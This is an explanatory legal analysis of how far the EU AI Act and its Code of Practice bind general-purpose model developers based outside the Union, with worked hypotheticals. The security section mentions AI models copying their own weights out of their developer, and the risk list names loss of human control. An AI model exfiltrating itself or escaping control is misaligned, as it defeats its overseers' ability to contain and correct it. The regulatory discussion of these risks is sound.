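# What the EU AI Act can and cannot require of frontier AI developers outside the Union

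## What does the AI Act regulate, and who enforces it against model developers?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, followed on 27 July 2026. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the large models inside products such as ChatGPT.

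Article 2 applies those duties to any company that places such a model on the Union market, wherever the company is established. Most of the leading developers are based outside the Union, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of models under the Act, and only the last comes from a European company. Whether the Act can govern the most capable models therefore depends largely on how far it reaches beyond the Union's borders.

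### A law about products on a market

The Union can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For the AI Act, that power comes mainly from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the Union to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. EurLexa, an index of Union legislation, also lists Article 16, on personal data, as a legal basis. Accordingly, Article 1 of the Act names the functioning of the internal market as a purpose before health, safety and fundamental rights.

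The drafters took much of the AI Act's legal framework from European product-safety law, which covers things like toys, lifts and medical devices. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, include product-safety terms such as importers and distributors, CE markings, recalls and withdrawals, and "market surveillance authorities", the national bodies that check products already on sale. Under rules of this kind, a manufacturer in Ohio has no duties to the Union for a lift until someone offers it in Europe.

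Most of the Act's duties for model developers depend on "placing on the market", meaning the first time a company makes a model available on the Union market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not require a licence to train a model, however large.

The Act also covers some aspects of development. A provider must usually document how it trained and tested its model, and for the riskiest models Article 55 requires it to assess risks that stem from development as well as from use. But these duties also depend on the market, because Article 3 defines a provider as one that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company can be a provider even if it gives its model away for free.

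### Systems and models

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a usable product or tool. Article 3 defines it as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that developers can build into many such systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model inside the ChatGPT system.

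The rules for AI systems depend on what the systems are used for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, sorts them into four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The third covers uses subject only to transparency duties, and the fourth covers the many remaining uses, which pose minimal or no risk.

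This scheme fits a general-purpose model badly, because the same model can help write a poem in one product and screen job applicants in another. According to *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an introductory note on the regulation, the first draft of the Act contained no rules for such models; legislators added them as generative AI spread. Article 3(63) now defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

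Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on the model, but Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from these two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have considerably more duties, so that classification is the important one for frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability.

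### What counts as systemic risk

Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, with a significant impact on the Union market and the potential to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

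Evaluating capabilities is slow and open to dispute, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as digits with an exponent. Training a large model consists mostly of such steps. A processor performing 10^15 of them per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such processors would need less than twelve days. Engineers often estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) in the training material, then multiplying by six. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

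The compute threshold can go out of date because better methods yield the same capability from less computation. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when the state of the art makes it necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Designation applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

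### The ESM3 problem

ESM3, a biology model that EvolutionaryScale built to design proteins, shows why that restriction matters. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional shape or biological function, and the model fills in what is missing. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, but the larger versions, with 7 and 98 billion, are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests for safety.

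In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with a chain of seven steps that an attacker would have to complete to use a biological weapon. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They relied on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. Other researchers they cite doubt that current tools of this kind add much real-world danger.

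Their legal argument is stronger, and it does not depend on how dangerous ESM3 is. The Act never defines "significant generality", so it is unclear whether a model that performs many different tasks within biology has it. Recital 98 suggests that such a model does, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. But under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the duties, a model must be trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 instead produces amino-acid sequences and atomic coordinates. The guidelines also list a model trained specifically to model physical systems as an example of one that does not qualify.

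The smallest version, which anyone can download, probably fails the test on compute as well as on language. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for it, ten times the Commission's figure. That is hard to reconcile with its 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, for which the usual rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations in a single pass through the data, well below the Commission's figure. The reported number fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better.

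Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the input and output types that the Commission may consider when designating a model, but under the guidelines a model that handles only such sequences does not count as general-purpose and so cannot be designated. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore read "generality" more broadly, classify ESM3 as a general-purpose model and then designate it. Qureshi and colleagues regard this as the easiest short-term remedy and also want the Commission to revise its guidelines. Until it does, a developer of biological models has good reason to think that the systemic-risk duties do not apply to it.

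### Risk to whom, and to what market?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the definition on broader grounds. One objection concerns the word "specific", which they think is best read to mean that a risk counts as systemic only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in older ones. That reading excludes a serious danger that both present equally. It also lets a model leave the category because competitors have overtaken it, even though its users and its risks stay the same. One of their examples is the use of image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. The Union has since addressed that harm through the Omnibus, which bans AI systems that make such pictures without consent but leaves the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

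Hacker and colleagues also object to the requirement that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the Union market. Read narrowly, this refers to commercial effects, so mass discrimination or damage to democratic debate would not fit easily. They suggest that the wording may come from the Act's basis in Article 114 and its roots in product safety. However, they note that the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, has the same treaty basis and no such condition.

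They prefer a wider reading, in which the market includes the rights and protections that Union law builds into it. That seems the better view, because Article 3(65) lists negative effects on public health, safety, public security and fundamental rights as ways a model can affect the market. Even so, the effects have to be felt in the Union, and Article 55 likewise refers to systemic risks "at Union level". These provisions do not require a developer in California to assess harm that would fall only on people outside Europe.

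### Who enforces the rules

Only the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. National authorities cannot bring their own cases against a developer under these rules. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal standing, and Article 3(47) treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission.

Market surveillance authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI systems. The main exception concerns frontier developers. When one company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, the AI Office has exclusive competence over the system too. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI thus deals with the AI Office over GPT-5 and, for most purposes, over ChatGPT. In these cases, national authorities still supervise some systems,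 such as those for critical infrastructure and those that form part of regulated products.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports this work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, and it can send the Commission alerts that may lead to a designation.

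Supervision of models is concentrated in Brussels, so a foreign developer does not have to deal with 27 different regulators. But this supervision depends heavily on the staff and expertise of a single office, and the Omnibus now requires the Union to give that office adequate resources. Member states were slow to name their own authorities. Marcelin reports that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries.

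### The timetable and the Omnibus

The duties on model providers began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives most of the dates below, and Article 111 of the Act sets the deadline for older models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
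| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers, including fines; transparency rules for AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the Union market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI systems |

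The Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk systems but not those for model providers. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, so the classification rules, the 10^25 FLOP presumption and the providers' duties are unchanged from 2024.

Two changes do affect these companies. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to give formal legal approval to a code of practice for model providers. It assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and according to recital 41, providers may rely on a code that passes. The larger change is to the supervision of systems. The Omnibus extended the AI Office's exclusive competence to groups that build a model in one subsidiary and sell a chatbot through another, and it gave the Office detailed powers to inspect those products and impose penalties. These new powers apply to the systems, so the Commission still depends on separate powers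 in the original Act for the models inside them.

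## When does a model built outside the Union count as being on the EU market?

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists who the Act applies to, and two of its points matter most to a developer with no office in Europe. Point (a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or put AI systems into service there, wherever those providers are based. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union when the output of their AI system is used inside it. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.) Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus changed neither these points nor the definitions they depend on.

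Point (a) applies to both systems and models, but point (c) applies only to systems. A foreign laboratory therefore comes under the rules for models only if it places a model on the Union market.

### Output used in Europe

Point (c) is meant to stop Union companies from avoiding the Act by having AI work done elsewhere. Recital 22, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the example of a Union company that hires a contractor abroad to run data from the Union through a high-risk AI system there and send back the results. This purpose is narrower than the wording, which at first sight seems to cover almost any AI company in the world, since a reader in Lyon can receive text written by a chatbot in Texas.

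The recital limits the rule to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article requires only that the output is used there. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a foreign company cannot be sure it is exempt just because it did not intend its output to be used in the Union.

Suppose a recruitment firm in Chicago screens applicants for a client in Milan, using software that another American company built on a third company's model. The recruitment firm, as deployer, and the software company, as provider of the system, could both have duties under the rules for high-risk systems once those take effect. This arrangement alone does not give the company that trained the model any duties as a model provider, because sending a ranked list of applicants to Milan does not supply anyone there with the model.

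Many frontier developers build both the model and the chatbot, and point (c) could apply to the chatbot even if the company turns European customers away. It would trigger the rules for systems, such as the prohibitions and the transparency duties, but not the risk assessments that Article 55 requires for the most capable models.

Even for systems, the drafting is untidy. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a system as someone who places it on the market or puts it into service, and Article 3(9) refers specifically to the Union market. Read literally, these definitions exclude a company that has done neither, so point (c) would have little effect on providers. Recital 22 makes clear that legislators did not want that result, but it does not support extending point (c) to models, because it too refers only to AI systems.

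Much therefore depends on the distinction between a model and a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that definitions of "AI model" are sparse and often derive from definitions of systems, which makes it harder to apply a law that gives model providers and system providers different duties. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions from companies, follows recital 97 in saying that a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In its view, an AI agent built on a general-purpose model will usually be a system too. A developer can reasonably argue that it provides no system if it sells only raw access to a model, but not if it sells a finished agent.

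### Supply on the Union market

Under Article 3(9), a company places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free, so that others can distribute it or use it on the Union market. A free chatbot is enough if the company hopes to sell subscriptions later. Neither definition requires a minimum number of customers or mentions where the servers are.

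Recital 97 lists some of the ways a company can place a model on the market: software libraries, application programming interfaces (which let a customer's software send requests to the model), direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add cloud services, copies on a customer's own infrastructure, web chatbots and mobile apps. They also count a company's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

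Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls these clarifications useful but not sufficient in themselves. The guidelines' wording supports that view, since every example except the one on internal use includes the words "on the Union market". The examples show that providing a model through an interface counts the same as offering it for download, but they don't explain when an interface run from California is on the Union market.

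Article 3(10) requires a model to be supplied for the Union market, but some lawyers give a broader answer. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* tells non-EU providers that they are within scope if their model is accessible in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses similar language when it describes placing on the market as "the first availability on the Union market". This is a sensible warning to companies, but it goes further than the Article. It would be odd to say a Korean service is on sale in Belgium because someone in Brussels can open its website, when it accepts only Korean phone numbers and bank cards.

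The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, for the general meaning of placing on the market. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Union's law on market surveillance, an online offer counts as being on the Union market if the seller targets end users there. Relevant signs include where the seller delivers, the languages of the offer and the means of payment. It is not enough that people in a member state can open the website. Legislators wrote this test for products, so applying it to general-purpose models is an analogy, though a natural one given the Act's origins in product safety. For a model, the equivalent signs would include European billing addresses, prices in euros, a sales team in Dublin, or a list of supported countries that includes Union members.

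Because of the word "first" in Article 3(9), it also matters what counts as one model. The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long initial training on a large body of data, as a single model. It acknowledges that a version a company sells as new may therefore not be a new model under the Act.

Suppose a developer sells one version of a model in Europe, trains it further, and offers the improved version only in the United States. If both versions come from the same pre-training run, the improved version belongs to a model that is already on the Union market, and the developer must continue to assess that model's risks throughout its life. The guidelines do not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from them. A developer that wants to keep a new release outside the Act would be safer basing it on a new pre-training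 run. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether two versions share a pre-training run, because developers often keep information about training secret.

The same approach can help a developer. If the original version of a model was on the Union market before 2 August 2025, a later version may also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the model rules.

### Models inside other companies' products

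A model can also reach Europe inside a product. In the simplest case, covered by Recital 97, a company builds its own model into its own AI system and offers that system on the market or puts it into service, and the model then counts as being on the market too. OpenAI could not avoid the model rules by offering Europeans ChatGPT without selling them direct access to GPT-5.

The question is harder to answer when another company brings the model into the Union. Suppose a Brazilian firm buys access to a Canadian model, builds it into a customer-service app and sells the app in Spain. The Canadian developer has dealt with nobody in the Union. In the European Commission's view, the model is still on the Union market once the app is, and the Canadian developer is normally the model's provider.

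There is one exception. If the developer has excluded distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in systems meant for that market, the Brazilian firm becomes the model's provider. It then has a model provider's duties as well as any duties it has for its app. The Commission says it takes this position because it wants every general-purpose model in use in the Union to comply with the Act.

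The first half of this rule has reasonable support in the text. A developer that sells access without territorial limits has arguably supplied the model for use anywhere, including the Union. That argument no longer applies if the developer expressly excludes the Union, because it has then supplied the model only for use elsewhere.

The second half is weaker. A provider under Article 3(3) must have developed the model or had it developed, and the Brazilian firm did neither; it bought access to an existing model. Recital 97 does not help, because it covers a company that integrates its own model into a system. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which could decide that the Commission has tried to fill a gap that only legislators can fill. The app could then be lawful to sell in Spain even though nobody had a provider's duties for the model inside it.

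Even if the rule is valid, the Brazilian firm would struggle to comply, because a customer with access only through an interface knows little about the training, testing and data that a provider normally has to document. The rule therefore seems more likely to discourage firms from bringing excluded models into Europe than to bring those models into compliance.

The guidelines do not explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. Contract or licence terms seem the natural place for one, because a company building on the model has to accept them. To match the Commission's wording, the terms would have to exclude both distribution and use in the Union, and mention products intended for sale there. Blocking European internet addresses is unlikely to be enough, because the Brazilian firm's servers would send their requests from São Paulo even if every user of the app were in Madrid.

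A developer that excludes Europe in its licence also gives up the open-source exemption, because the Commission accepts a licence for that purpose only if anyone interested can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If the exclusion turned out to be ineffective, neither the developer nor a firm that brought the model into the Union could rely on the exemption.

### Products kept out of Europe

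Companies have often withheld AI products from the Union, though sometimes only for a few months. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the Union. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in June that Google had not yet given it enough information about privacy, and Google launched Bard in the Union on 13 July. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, and in the Union at the end of February 2025.

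Licence exclusions have lasted longer. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, it denied individuals domiciled in the Union and companies with their principal place of business there the rights to the versions that can process images. Meta had complained that summer about unpredictable European regulation. It kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.

Meta's terms stop European developers from building on Llama 4, but they make an exception for the end users of products that contain these models. An American company can therefore build Llama 4 into an app and offer it to people in Germany. These terms are hard to describe as a clear exclusion of use on the Union market, and under the Commission's guidelines Meta would probably remain the provider of the model inside the app.

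Tencent, the Chinese technology company, went further with Hunyuan-Large, a language model whose weights it published in November 2024. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The licence excludes the Union from the territory it covers and forbids use of the model or its output outside that territory. This comes much closer to the Commission's test. Because the licence also covers output, Tencent can argue that it never intended any use described in point (c). Tencent repeated the exclusion for another model, Hunyuan-A13B, in June 2025.

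All of these decisions came before 2 August 2025, when the duties of model providers began, so none of them tests the Act directly. The dispute over Bard concerned data protection, which remains a separate reason to delay a product. The two licences both appear to exclude Europe, but because their wording differs, the Commission would probably treat Meta as a provider and Tencent as outside the rules.

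### Four releases by one laboratory

Larch, a hypothetical commercial laboratory in Vancouver with no office in the Union, illustrates the remaining uncertainties. In 2026 it finishes a general-purpose model from a fresh pre-training run, so no earlier version is on the Union market. It is considering four ways to release the model.

**An interface open to European customers.** Larch sells access to its model through a programming interface, and a software firm in Lisbon opens an account. The Act almost certainly applies, even though the model runs on servers in British Columbia and the firm uses only a free trial. Larch has made the model available "on the Union market" within Article 3(9), and both recital 97 and the guidelines list programming interfaces as a way to do this. Article 2(1)(a) covers Larch even though it is based in Canada.

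Larch refuses accounts with European billing addresses, blocks European internet addresses and forbids use in the Union in its terms of service. The Act's rules for models probably do not apply, because Larch has not supplied the model "for distribution or use on the Union market", as Article 3(10) requires. This holds even when a student in Vienna disguises her location to use the model, at least if Larch makes an honest effort to enforce its terms.

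The answer is less certain if Larch relies on the technical block alone. A foreign customer could build the model into a product for Europe without breaking Larch's terms, and the Commission would treat Larch as the provider. Larch would also weaken its position if it kept supplying a large customer that it knew was selling to Europeans, although the guidelines do not say how much a developer must do to enforce its own exclusion. If Larch runs a chatbot and the chatbot's output is used in the Union, the separate rules for systems could still apply under point (c).

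**A preview for twelve American partners.** Larch gives twelve companies in the United States early access to look for flaws in their own software. One of the companies has forty engineers in Munich. Whether the model counts as being on the EU market is less certain here than in the other three cases. The general problem became a practical one in 2026 with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

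If the contract limits access to staff in the United States, the rules for models probably do not apply. If it lets every employee use the model, there are reasonable arguments either way. In favor of applying them, Article 3(10) covers supply for "use" on the Union market, and the engineers in Munich use the model there for commercial work. The text does not require a public launch, and the guidelines' example of a copy on a customer's own infrastructure suggests that a single customer can be enough.

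On the other hand, Larch has offered the model only to an American company under an American contract. One can argue that the Union market is a place where companies trade, and that nobody has traded the model in Germany. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that does not become a provider by buying licences for its staff. But this does not settle Larch's position, because the model in that example is assumed to be on the Union market already, and the example concerns the employer rather than the developer.

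The details of the contract would probably decide the matter. If Larch knows about the Munich office and agrees to its access, the case for applying the Act is somewhat stronger than the case against. It is stronger still if the engineers work for a separate German subsidiary that has its own account with Larch, since Larch then has a customer in the Union. If a few employees only log in while travelling, the Commission would be unlikely to treat the model as being on the market.

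The exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) probably does not cover Larch's preview. It does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and partners that use the model to check software their customers rely on would find it hard to argue that they are only testing it in a laboratory. Calling the release a preview also does not help Larch if it has already supplied the model for use in the Union.

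**Open weights downloaded in France.** Larch uploads the model's weights to a public repository in the United States under a licence that lets anyone use them, and a company in Toulouse downloads them. The Act very probably applies. The guidelines list an upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market", and they treat the developer that uploads the model as the provider even when someone else runs the repository. The download in Toulouse is useful evidence, but the earlier upload matters more because it made the model available to people in the Union.

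The remaining doubt is about the words "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission says only that an open-source release "can constitute" placing on the market. Larch is a company and presumably publishes its model to attract customers or build its reputation, so it would struggle to argue that the release is not commercial. A group of volunteers with nothing to sell would have a better argument.

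The answer is much less certain if Larch uses a licence like Tencent's, which excludes the Union, but leaves the files where anyone in Toulouse can download them. The exclusion seems clear enough to meet the Commission's test, and on the Commission's view, a French company that built the model into a product would become the model's provider. But that test concerns firms that put the model into systems. The guidelines do not address a developer that forbids European use in its licence but does nothing to prevent European downloads, and the Commission could argue that the upload itself supplies the model to the Union market, whatever the licence terms.

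The guidelines also do not cover someone who copies the files to another repository and offers them to Europeans without building a product. That person did not develop the model and may not offer it under a new name, so they do not fit the definition of a provider well. Larch could cite its licence to argue that it never agreed to the copy. Once the weights are public, European companies may therefore be able to obtain a model for which the Commission would struggle to identify a provider.

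## What must a foreign developer do once its model is covered?

If Larch, the hypothetical laboratory in Vancouver, sells access to its model in Lisbon, it has the same duties as a developer in Paris. As a company outside the Union, it must also appoint a representative in the Union. If the model has systemic risk, the work of complying starts before training has finished.

### When the duties begin

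In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model's life cycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. Since Article 55 also covers risks from development, testing a finished model shortly before launch is not enough.

The law is less clear about a model that is still in training, because its developer does not yet count as its provider. Yet Article 52 is plainly meant to make some developers contact the Commission at this stage. The provisions are consistent if the early duties apply to developers that intend to release the model in the Union. A developer with no such plan can argue that it has no duties to the Commission yet. If it later decides to release the model there, it will have to account for risks that arose during development, using whatever records it kept at the time.

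The developer must first formally notify the Commission. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must do so within two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers can know this early because training on this scale takes considerable planning and they allocate the computing resources in advance, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

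Suppose Larch decides on 1 March 2027 to train its next model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, and reserves the processors. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, its notice is due by 15 March, perhaps months before training ends.

The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Larch can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if it finds it poorly substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

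A developer gains little by failing to notify the European Commission, because the Commission can designate a model it learns about by other means. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The number of companies that must notify it may change, since the Commission describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

### A representative in the Union

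Before release, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it by written mandate. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. Under Article 54, in the 2024 version reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after release and answer reasoned requests from the AI Office.

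The representative must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. In principle, this gives the Commission a source of warnings close to the company. However, Article 54 requires the representative only to be established in the Union and does not require it to be independent. A developer can therefore apparently appoint its own EU subsidiary, which is unlikely to report its parent.

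### Records, copyright and training data

Four further duties apply to general-purpose models with or without systemic risk, subject to the open-source exemption. The first, in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, is to prepare technical documentation that includes the results of the model's evaluations. Annex XI adds details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, computing power used in training and known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

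The second duty is to companies that build on the model. If a software firm in Lisbon wants to put Larch's model into a product, Larch must give it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet the firm's own duties under the Act. Larch can withhold trade secrets. The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers both kinds of documentation, and signatories promise in it to keep the documentation current (European Commission, 2025).

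European rightsholders can opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that training involves. The copyright policy must explain how the provider finds and respects these opt-outs. Under Recital 106, this duty applies wherever the training takes place. A laboratory that trained its model in Virginia, on copies that were legal under American law, would still have to respect European opt-outs before selling the model in Europe.

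That is one of the Act's widest claims over conduct abroad, and a court may not uphold it. Copyright is territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying in that country. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and a developer can argue that Union law never applied to copying in Virginia. The recital clearly supports the Commission's side, but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks.

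Finally, the summary of training content must be sufficiently detailed and follow a template from the AI Office. It is the only document that Article 53 requires providers to make public.

### The extra duties for systemic risk

For a model with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable.

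The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments for companies whose models have systemic risk. Following them does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, as the chapter acknowledges. The Code is also voluntary, so if a company broke a commitment, the Commission would still have to show that it had failed in a duty under the Act itself.

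### The risk framework

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The framework normally defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and sets out the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The signatory must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

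Every signatory has to analyse four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also consider other risks, such as those to privacy and non-discrimination, but must analyse them in full only if it concludes that they are systemic. Developers thus have much more discretion over fundamental rights than over weapons or hacking. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology urges the Commission not to spend its enforcement resources solely on cyber-offence and loss of control (quoted in Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The Code makes it easier for the Commission to focus on those two risks, because every signatory must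 analyse them.

The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. If Larch sends its notice on 15 March 2027, it must approve the framework by 12 April and give the AI Office access by 19 April. While the model is still in training, the Office can therefore learn how the company plans to manage risk.

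During development, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It has to allow a safety margin in case the tests miss some of what the model can do. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

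The security commitment specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. They include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyber-attacks. They also include insiders, among them AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company. A developer has to plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

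### The model report

The framework covers the company's general approach, while a Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model. In it, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each such evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation. It also describes the safeguards, their limitations, and how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

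The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. It can redact only what it must under the national security laws that bind it. An American or Chinese developer's own government can therefore keep some information from the AI Office.

Even without redactions, the timing gives the AI Office little influence over the release. Larch can deliver its report on the morning of launch. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers Larch to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any development that materially changes the wider risks, such as a training technique that makes models much more capable. The Code gives the Office no set time to read either version before the public can use the model.

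Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach the Union a few weeks later than other markets while companies finish their compliance work. That seems plausible, because a developer must complete the full assessment before releasing a model in the Union. Larch could still release the model in Canada first.

The company must update the report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in capability. If the company makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the Union. It must send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour are unchanged or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

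### Outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must normally have the model tested by qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on the company financially and are not under its control. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, the evaluators should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests can keep tests from showing what it is able to do.

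There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. A developer can rarely use this exception for a new frontier model, which usually scores higher than its predecessors. The second applies when a developer searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer can still release the model, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

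Under the Code, the company chooses its evaluators and the AI Office has no say. The process therefore depends on how honestly the company searches for evaluators and how well it cooperates with them. After release, the company must also give other independent evaluators free access to the model. It promises not to retaliate against those who follow the Code's conditions, and in most cases it cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This allows a critical evaluator to publish results that the company would prefer to keep private.

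### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
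- an infringement of Union rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

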